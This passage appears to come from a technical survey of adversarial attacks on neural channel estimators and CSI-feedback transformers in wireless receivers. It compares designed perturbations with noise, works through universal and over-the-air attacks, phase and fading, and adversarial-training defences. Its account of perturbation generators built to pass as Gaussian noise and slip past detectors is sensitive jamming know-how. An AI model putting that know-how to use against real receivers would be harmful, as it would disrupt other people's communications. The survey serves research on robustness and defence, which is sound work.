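It is unclear how much of the 8.5 dB advantage over noise comes from exploiting the neural network, because Saini and colleagues compare their attack only with noise spread over the whole grid. If two of the 14 time slots carry pilots, concentrating the noise on them raises its power there by the same 8.5 dB. Gaussian noise with an average PSR of −10 dB would then reach −1.5 dB in the pilot slots, the level at which noise over the whole grid makes half the blocks fail. Pilot-only noise would probably do somewhat less damage because it leaves the data slots clean. But a conventional pilot jammer with no knowledge of the weights might still achieve much of what the designed perturbation does.

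The near-total failure on the attacker's own channel at −12 dB is harder to explain by concentration alone, because noise confined to two slots would reach only −3.5 dB there. The design clearly matters in that case, but it uses knowledge of the current noise that no outside attacker could have.

### A transformer with a stronger test

Zhai and colleagues attacked a transformer that compresses a phone's LMMSE channel estimate to 208 bits and reconstructs it at the base station. The transformer does not estimate the channel itself.

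Compression also masks gradients. The encoder produces 104 numbers and rounds each to one of four levels. A tiny change in a number usually leaves its level unchanged, so the gradient of the rounded output is zero almost everywhere. Zhai and colleagues use the real rounding to compute the output, but replace its derivative with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Without this approximation, the attack would make the network look perfectly robust.

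Their comparisons also separate the benefits of power, aim and design better than the other studies do. At a transmit PSR of −4 dB, with a strong direct path from the attacker to the phone, the base station's reconstruction had the following errors.

| Attack | NMSE at the phone | NMSE at the base station |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 dB | −10.83 dB |
| Gaussian noise, not aimed | −16.30 dB | −10.31 dB |
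| Gaussian noise, aimed at the phone | −2.73 dB | −4.45 dB |
| Fixed waveform against the LMMSE filter | 5.63 dB | −1.82 dB |
| Fixed waveform against the whole chain | 2.89 dB | 0.62 dB |
| Generated waveforms against the whole chain | 2.80 dB | 0.84 dB |

The generated waveforms and the aimed noise arrived at the phone with energies within 0.1 dB of each other, but the generated waveforms caused 5.3 dB more error at the base station because of their design. A waveform that Zhai and colleagues designed against the linear filter alone produced an error of −1.82 dB. Targeting the transformer as well raised the error by 2.4 dB for the same type of waveform. Much of the vulnerability therefore lies in the classical estimator that feeds the network.

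The waveform designed to attack the filter does more damage to the phone's estimate but less to the base station's reconstruction. The transformer evidently removes some large input errors and passes on some smaller ones, so an attacker who wants to damage the reconstruction can't simply maximise the MSE of the channel estimate.

#### Attacking the defended network again

Zhai and colleagues also used adversarial training, but with a generator that produces the attacks instead of a single gradient step. In each training round, they update the generator twice to raise the reconstruction error, then update the transformer once to lower the average of its clean and attacked errors. The LMMSE filter stays fixed throughout.

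The important difference is that, for the test, the final defended transformer was frozen and a new attacker was trained against it from scratch, with the same energy limit and knowledge of the channel. This prevents the defence from benefiting merely because the old attack no longer fits the model. Against these new attackers, the defence lowered the NMSE by 2.40 to 3.79 dB across six combinations of channel and power.

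This gain of 2.4 to 3.8 dB is much less impressive than the nearly flat results of Catak and colleagues, but much easier to believe. The attack in the table had raised the error by more than 11 dB, so most of the damage remains. The test conditions were also favourable, because Zhai and colleagues trained a separate defended network for each attacker channel and power level, neither of which a real receiver would know in advance.

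### Newer estimators without a published attack

A limited search, which may have missed some papers, found no published adversarial attack on a transformer that estimates the channel directly from pilots, or on an estimator that uses a diffusion or flow model. The robustness claimed for such estimators is usually to natural variations. *AdaFortiTran* (2025), for example, describes a compact transformer that stays accurate across a range of SNRs, delay spreads and Doppler shifts. An estimator can handle all of these and still make large errors under a small perturbation designed to mislead it.

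The flow-based estimator of Jiang and colleagues starts with a rough channel estimate and improves it repeatedly. One part of each round moves the estimate towards channels that are likely under a generative model, and another part pulls it back into agreement with the received pilots. This process is proved to have "global asymptotic stability", which means that it settles on a fixed answer. The proof doesn't limit how far that answer moves when an attacker changes the pilots.

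The step that enforces agreement with the pilots could help an attacker. If a perturbation resembles the effect of a plausible false echo, the method has to fit it, just as the classical imaging method in Genzel and colleagues' study reconstructed ellipses that an attack had added to the data. The method is also designed for systems with fewer pilots than antennas, where several channels can fit the same measurements and the generative model determines which one is returned.

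Such an estimator would be difficult to test. A gradient attack would have to backpropagate the error through every round of refinement, as it did through ten rounds of decoding in the neural receivers. The gradient could shrink along the way, so a failed PGD attack would be evidence of robustness only if supported by tests with transferred perturbations, gradient-free searches and noise of equal energy.

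## Attacks that must travel over the air

Most of the simulated attackers so far add their perturbation directly at the receiver, either at the antennas or at a later processing stage. An attacker with only a transmitter must choose its signal before the pilot arrives. It can't control the phase at which the signal arrives, and the channel distorts the signal on the way. Few studies model all of these constraints. *Intelligent Disruption* lists 17 earlier attacks on wireless neural networks, and only 4 of them include the channel between the attacker and the receiver.

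A study may call its attack "physical" without modeling the channel between the attacker and the receiver. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) lists fading, timing offsets and Doppler shifts as reasons why simulated perturbations fail over the air, but its equations add the perturbation directly to the received signal. The attack is physical only in that it doesn't depend on the message being sent.

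### One perturbation for every signal

An attacker who can't see the current signal needs one that works on most signals. For a channel estimator, this changes the attacker's problem to

maximise over s the average of ‖f(x·h + g·s + w) − h‖² subject to ‖s‖ ≤ ε

where the average runs over the legitimate channel h, the noise w and, if the attacker doesn't know it, its own channel g. Researchers call the solution s a universal perturbation.

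In practice the attacker approximates the average with a mean over recorded or simulated samples. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) describes two ways to solve the problem for neural decoders. One is projected gradient ascent with the gradient averaged over all samples. The other requires less computation and derives a single direction from the gradients of the individual samples. Kim and colleagues use a similar method to attack modulation classifiers. They design a perturbation for each recorded signal, stack the perturbations in a matrix and transmit its principal component, the direction they have most in common.

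For an attacker who doesn't know the estimator's current error, the best small universal perturbation is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ averaged over signals, where J is the network's Jacobian. How much weaker it is than a perturbation tailored to each signal depends on whether the network is sensitive to the same direction across signals.

Suppose a network takes 64 real inputs, multiplies one direction by 3 and leaves the other 63 unchanged. Random noise of energy 1 adds an average of (9 + 63)/64 = 1.125 to the error, while an attacker who sees the signal can add 9 with the same energy. If the amplified direction is the same for every signal, a universal perturbation also adds 9, which is 9 dB more than noise. If the network amplifies one of the 64 directions for half of the signals and another for the rest, the best universal perturbation adds 5, or 6.5 dB more than noise. If the amplified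 direction is equally likely to be any of the 64, a universal perturbation adds 1.125 and has no advantage over noise.

An LMMSE filter applies the same matrix to every signal, so a universal perturbation can exploit its weak direction as well as one tailored to each signal. A neural network can be more or less vulnerable than this filter. Some of the perturbations that Saini and colleagues optimised on one set of channels still worked on others, so the weak directions of their neural receivers evidently overlap somewhat across channels.

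### What phase and fading cost

An unknown phase does surprisingly little to a non-targeted attack. Suppose the attacker's signal arrives rotated by a random angle, the same on every tone. The rotated perturbation is a mixture of δ and jδ, and on average each of them gets half of the energy. The average added error is therefore

½·(‖Jδ‖² + ‖J(jδ)‖²)

Even if the network does not respond to jδ, the perturbation rotated by 90°, half of the damage remains, so the attacker loses at most 3 dB. The attacker loses nothing against an LMMSE filter, because rotating the input of a complex matrix only rotates its output. The 3 dB limit holds while the network responds roughly linearly, and the loss is measured relative to an attacker who doesn't know the receiver's current error.

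A targeted attack fails under the same rotation, because an attacker who can't control the phase moves the estimate further from the target on average. To make an LS estimator return a false channel h_t instead of the true channel h, the attacker must add the displacement d = h_t − h. If d arrives with a random phase, the average squared distance from the estimate to h_t is 2‖d‖², compared with ‖d‖² if the attacker sends nothing.

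Fading also changes the amplitude on each tone. An attacker who knows g can divide by it, so that the intended pattern arrives exactly, or multiply by its complex conjugate, which puts more power where the channel is strong. Suppose g is 1 on one tone and 0.1 on another, and the network's gradient is equally large on both. With a transmit power of 1, dividing by g delivers a received power of 0.02, split evenly between the tones. Multiplying by the conjugate delivers 0.99, nearly all of it on the strong tone. This badly distorts the received pattern, but to first order it does five times as much damage.

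Kim and colleagues found the same in simulation. Against their modulation classifier, the attack that maximised received power did clearly better than the one that inverted the channel. They also found that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver fails at another, so an attacker targeting several receivers has to design for all their channels together.

The channel can also help the defender. Saini and colleagues point out that a real jammer's signal arrives through a channel that the receiver could estimate. A receiver with several antennas might use that estimate to suppress the jammer. This defense is impossible when a simulated attacker sets every entry of δ independently.

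### A generator instead of a fixed pattern

Bahramali and colleagues use a generator that turns a new random number z into a new perturbation for each transmission, because a receiver can learn a fixed pattern and subtract it. They train the generator to maximise the average change in the victim's output over signals and z, and rescale any perturbation that exceeds the power limit. To account for the unknown phase, they rotate each perturbation by a random angle during training.

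One of their three targets is an OFDM receiver with 64 tones, a fully connected network that follows a published design. It takes 256 real numbers as input, half from a block of pilots and half from the data block that follows, and outputs 16 values that represent transmitted bits. The receiver never produces a channel estimate, so they measured bit error rate instead of channel MSE. The perturbation covers both the pilots and the data block, so a wrong bit may come from a bad implicit estimate of the channel or from direct interference with the data, and the bit error rate can't separate the two.

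The tests covered SNRs from 5 to 25 dB at a received PSR of −10 and −20 dB. Without a defence, the generator raised the bit error rate only slightly more than a fixed universal pattern did. An attack designed on a substitute convolutional network and transferred to the fully connected victim did slightly less damage than the attack with full knowledge. The substitute was trained on data from the same distribution as the victim's, which favours the attacker, because a real attacker would have to guess at the channels in the victim's surroundings.

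The generator matters more once the receiver defends itself. Bahramali and colleagues tried adversarial training and also had the receiver estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Against the fixed pattern, the defender averaged the perturbation over 10,000 known pilot signals and subtracted the result, which removed the attack completely. Against the generator, the outcome depended on what the defender knew.

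| Defender | Effect of subtraction on the generator attack |
|---|---|
| Averages the disturbance over 10,000 pilots | helps, until the attacker trains the generator to vary its output |
| Knows the generator's structure and trains its own copy | makes the errors worse |
| Has the attacker's exact generator | removes the attack |

In the middle row, the defender's copy learns different perturbations from the attacker's, so subtracting one of them amounts to a second attack on the same signal. The last row is harder to explain, because the defender subtracts a freshly generated perturbation instead of the one the attacker sent. That can work only if the generator's outputs are very similar or the defender also knows z.

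The main result for the OFDM receiver is a ninefold increase in the bit error rate, whereas a fixed pattern has a negligible effect. Bahramali and colleagues report this figure directly after a comparison under adversarial training, so it probably refers to a defended receiver. It's weaker evidence of a neural weakness than it seems.

A defence that subtracts a fixed pattern will fail against any signal the receiver can't predict, and Gaussian jamming is the simplest example. The comparison for this receiver doesn't include noise of equal energy, so it doesn't show how much better the generator is than a plain jammer.

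The perturbation's power alone could also produce an increase of this size. At an SNR of 25 dB, a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB is 15 dB stronger than the receiver's noise. If it were random noise, the effective SNR would fall from 25 to just under 10 dB. For an ideal receiver with perfect channel knowledge, decoding QPSK over Rayleigh fading, the bit error rate would then rise from about 0.16 to 4.5 percent, a factor of 28. The network has its own error floor, so its increase would be different, but random noise of this power could easily cause a ninefold increase.

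The random phase also seems inconsistent with the averaging defence. If the fixed pattern arrived with a new random phase each time, an average over 10,000 pilots would be close to zero, leaving the defender nothing to subtract. The defence worked completely, so either the phase stayed constant while the defender was measuring or the fixed pattern arrived without the rotation. A receiver could still recover a randomly rotated pattern from the correlations between its entries, but not with a simple average.

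#### Passing for noise

Bahramali and colleagues tested how closely the generator's perturbations resemble noise, but only for a different target, a system whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks. They used a separate network to distinguish the perturbations from Gaussian noise at a PSR of −6 dB. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and took 0.5 as the score of random guessing. The score was 0.99 when the generator was trained without regard to detection. A moderate penalty for recognisable perturbations lowered it to 0.61 with little loss of attack strength. A penalty ten times larger lowered it to 0.53 but made the attack much weaker.

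That trade-off is expected. A perturbation whose entries are independent and Gaussian, like the noise, does only as much damage as noise. A designed perturbation does more damage because it has some regularity, which the receiver could in principle look for. The F1 scores are for one small detector with a single hidden layer of 50 units, and a larger one might have found more.

### Software radios at 2.4 GHz

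Hou and colleagues did transmit their attack. They built a small 2.4 GHz network with two antennas at each end, using software-defined radios, whose signals a computer generates. Their perturbation generator, like that of Bahramali and colleagues, takes a random input and has a component that pushes the output towards a Gaussian distribution.

The receiver used three neural estimators in turn. The first places a denoising network inside an iterative algorithm that assumes the channel has few strong paths. The second is an LSTM, which uses the correlation between successive received signals. The third is a deep image prior, a network that needs no training data because its structure alone favours smooth, plausible channels. Hou and colleagues ran each estimator 1,000 times with the attack and 1,000 times without, in a static environment where the channel should have stayed the same.

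Without the attack, 80 percent of the distances between pairs of estimates were below 0.01. With it, they were above 0.5 for all three estimators. The attack made the estimates inconsistent when sent through a real channel with real timing errors.

It is hard to say more because Hou and colleagues limit the perturbation's power but don't state the limit, and didn't transmit noise of equal energy for comparison. They also had no independent measurement of the channel, so they couldn't report error relative to the true channel.

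Without the missing power figure, the results can't show whether the networks amplified the perturbation. For a rough calculation, suppose the channel has magnitude 1 and the errors in different estimates are independent and Gaussian. A typical distance of 0.5 then corresponds to an NMSE of about −9 dB, which an attacker could produce in a plain LS estimate by delivering random noise at a PSR of −9 dB. If the real perturbation was 20 dB weaker than this, the networks amplified it greatly, and if it was about as strong, they did nothing unusual. An untrained network did no better than the others, even though it has no fixed weights for an attacker to study in advance. This hints at ordinary interference, which would also have disturbed all three.

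The receiver easily detected a fixed perturbation from the constant increase in received power. It could still detect a perturbation that varied at random, because the values followed a nearly uniform distribution. When the attacker also made the values follow a Gaussian distribution, the detection rate fell to 8 percent or less.

That figure comes without a false-alarm rate, and a detector that raised the alarm at random 8 percent of the time would score the same. The test that the attacker evaded also checks only the distribution of individual values, so it would miss correlations between tones. In this experiment, a receiver would have detected the attack better by comparing successive channel estimates, which normally agree to within 0.01 in a static room but differed by more than 0.5 under attack. The receiver might mistake the change for movement, but movement shifts the channel smoothly,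 while these estimates jumped about.

### Injected pilots and a feedback network

Zhai and colleagues test their attack on a phone's LMMSE filter and the feedback transformer that follows it only in simulation, but they model the transmission from the attacker's 32 antennas much more fully.

At a transmit PSR of −4 dB, with a strong direct path between attacker and phone, steering Gaussian noise along that path raised the phone's NMSE by 13.6 dB. Optimising the waveform against the filter raised it by another 8.4 dB, which is the effect of the waveform's shape if the waveform delivered about as much power to the phone as the steered noise. In the section on the most damaging perturbation, the worst pattern for the 11-echo LMMSE filter was 7.6 dB more damaging than noise, so 8.4 dB is about the advantage an attacker should gain from knowing a linear filter.

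#### Aiming at the estimate or at the reconstruction

The waveform optimised through the whole chain did less damage to the phone's estimate than the one aimed at the filter, but more to the base station's reconstruction (0.62 against −1.82 dB). Compression probably explains this. The encoder reduces the phone's estimate from 1,728 real numbers (27 delays for each of the base station's 32 antennas, each with a real and an imaginary part) to 104, so it must discard most of the ways in which an estimate can vary. An attack aimed only at the filter puts energy into errors that the encoder then removes, which optimising through the encoder avoids.

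#### What the phone loses

The base station uses the reconstruction to aim its beam, so Zhai and colleagues also report how well the beam points and the data rate it supports. The table gives both for the same attacks. The middle column is the power that reaches the phone, as a fraction of what a perfect beam would deliver.

| Attack at −4 dB PSR, strong direct path | Share of a perfect beam's power | Rate (bits per second per hertz) |
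|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 3.290 |
| Legitimate pilots, copied | 0.920 | 3.289 |
| Gaussian noise, not steered | 0.911 | 3.277 |
| Gaussian noise, steered | 0.728 | 2.988 |
| Fixed waveform against the filter | 0.570 | 2.662 |
| Fixed waveform against the whole chain | 0.480 | 2.421 |
| Generated waveforms against the whole chain | 0.485 | 2.429 |

The strongest attack cuts the phone's data rate by about a quarter, a smaller loss than one would expect from the reconstruction's NMSE of 0.62 dB. A reconstruction of all zeros would have a smaller squared error, yet half of the beam's power still reaches the phone under the attack. A beam pointed in a random direction would deliver about 1/32 of the power and support roughly 0.4 bits per second per hertz.

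#### The value of knowing the channel

It can matter a great deal whether the attacker knows its own channel g exactly or only its statistics. Zhai and colleagues compared the two cases on the same ten attacker channels in each of three environments, at a PSR of −4 dB. Across the environments, the attacker's average gain stayed the same and only the share of the power that travels along the direct path changed.

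| Attacker's path to the phone | Reconstruction NMSE, statistics only | Reconstruction NMSE, exact channel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path 10 dB above the reflections | 0.82 dB | 1.27 dB |
| Direct path 4 dB above the reflections | −0.25 dB | 1.35 dB |
| No direct path | −8.59 dB | 1.27 dB |

Exact knowledge adds less than half a decibel when there is a strong direct path. Without a direct path, it adds almost 10 dB, and the data rate falls from 3.223 to 2.320 bits per second per hertz.

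An attacker that knows how the signal from each of its 32 antennas will arrive can adjust their phases so that the signals add up at the phone. A direct path makes most of those phases predictable from the geometry, so knowing the statistics is enough. If the signal arrives only by reflections, the phases are random and no steering direction is better than another on average, so an attacker that knows only the statistics is effectively sending unaimed interference. The last column hardly varies because an attacker that knows g exactly can align its antennas in any environment.

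The exact-channel attacker is a benchmark, not a realistic threat. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of the ten channels, with the channel held still. At 2 GHz, half a wavelength is 7.5 centimetres, and a phone carried at walking pace covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second. By then, a channel made only of reflections has largely changed, so the attacker would have to measure g and optimise its signal within that time.

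The statistical attacker also needs good information, including the direction of the direct path. If a row of 32 antennas faces the phone, with half-wavelength spacing and equal power on each antenna, the beam's first blind spot is 3.6 degrees off its centre. At 100 metres, an error of about 6 metres in the phone's position would put the phone in that blind spot.

Zhai and colleagues tested a mismatch in the strength of the direct path. They trained a generator for a direct path 2 dB stronger than the reflections and used it unchanged on other channels. When the direct path was 10 dB stronger, the generator produced a reconstruction NMSE of 2.04 dB at a PSR of −2 dB, compared with 2.83 dB for one trained for that channel. They note that the test doesn't cover errors in the other channel parameters. Of these, direction probably matters most.

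The attack's strength also varied between training runs. At a PSR of 0 dB with the strongest direct path, the linear NMSE averaged 2.9 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Some generators evidently produced much more effective waveforms than others, so even the largest figures are lower bounds on what an attacker with this power and knowledge could do.

#### Recovering some of the loss

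Adversarial training of the feedback network recovered 2.40 to 3.79 dB against retrained attackers. Testing only against the old attacker can overstate this gain. With the strongest direct path at −4 dB, the defended network reached −3.55 dB against the old generator, an apparent gain of 4.4 dB. A new generator trained against the defence raised this to −2.31 dB, removing more than a quarter of the apparent gain.

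The defence restores less of the beam's performance than of the NMSE. In the same setting, it raised the data rate from 2.429 to 2.586 bits per second per hertz, recovering about a fifth of the rate lost to the attack. The gain was larger at a PSR of 0 dB, where the rate rose from 1.684 to 2.251.

Zhai and colleagues also compared ways of training the defence. They gave every network the same amount of extra training and tested it against new attackers. The NMSE under attack was 2.46 dB with no defence, 2.32 dB after training on pilots with added Gaussian noise, 1.15 dB after training against one fixed generator, and −2.25 dB when the generator kept adapting during training. Added noise barely helped, although in the theory of Krainovic and colleagues, jittering, which also trains on noisy inputs, is the optimal defence for a linear denoiser. The attack arrives steered and concentrated in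 a few patterns, so unstructured noise of the same transmit power hardly resembles it.

The defence makes the network less accurate when there is no attack. In this comparison, NMSE on clean pilots was −12.28 dB for the undefended network and −10.29 dB for the defended one. Without a direct path, the defence raised NMSE by 0.1 dB or less.

### How much of the weakness is neural

Zhai and colleagues attack an estimator that is a fixed matrix, so the NMSE of 5.63 dB at the phone is the error of a standard filter. An attacker with 32 antennas, a direct path and the filter's coefficients can ruin the filter's estimate with less than half of the base station's transmit power. Targeting the transformer as well adds only 2.4 dB to the reconstruction error.

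Most of this would probably also apply to a neural estimator in the same phone. If the network has learned something close to the MMSE filter, it lets through the same patterns, so a waveform designed to attack one should also degrade the other's estimates.

An older study of channel feedback gives the clearest evidence that neural networks are specifically vulnerable to a universal perturbation. Liu and colleagues attacked CsiNet, a network that compresses a channel into 512 numbers at the phone and reconstructs it at the base station. They added the same vector to the 512 numbers every time and compared its effect with that of Gaussian noise of equal power. For a network trained with transmission noise at an SNR of 20 dB, a vector at a PSR of −30 dB raised the reconstruction NMSE by 14 dB. As they lowered the power, the effect of the noise fell towards zero, while the constant vector remained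 destructive.

The vector had only a tenth of the energy of the training noise, but all of it was in one direction. Training noise at 20 dB spreads 1 percent of the signal's energy over 512 directions, so the vector had about 50 times the energy that the network had learned to tolerate in any one direction. Concentrating the energy this way helps an attacker less against a channel estimator. With 72 pilots, the estimator's input has 144 real numbers, so a vector with the same ratio of perturbation to noise would have only about 14 times the energy of the training noise in its direction.

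In the attack on CsiNet, too, the perturbation reaches the base station with its shape intact, because Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its channel and compensates for it exactly. With no fading on the attacker's path and no phase error, their comparison with noise isolates the network's own sensitivity. No study that models or uses a transmitted signal includes this comparison for a network that estimates a channel from pilots.
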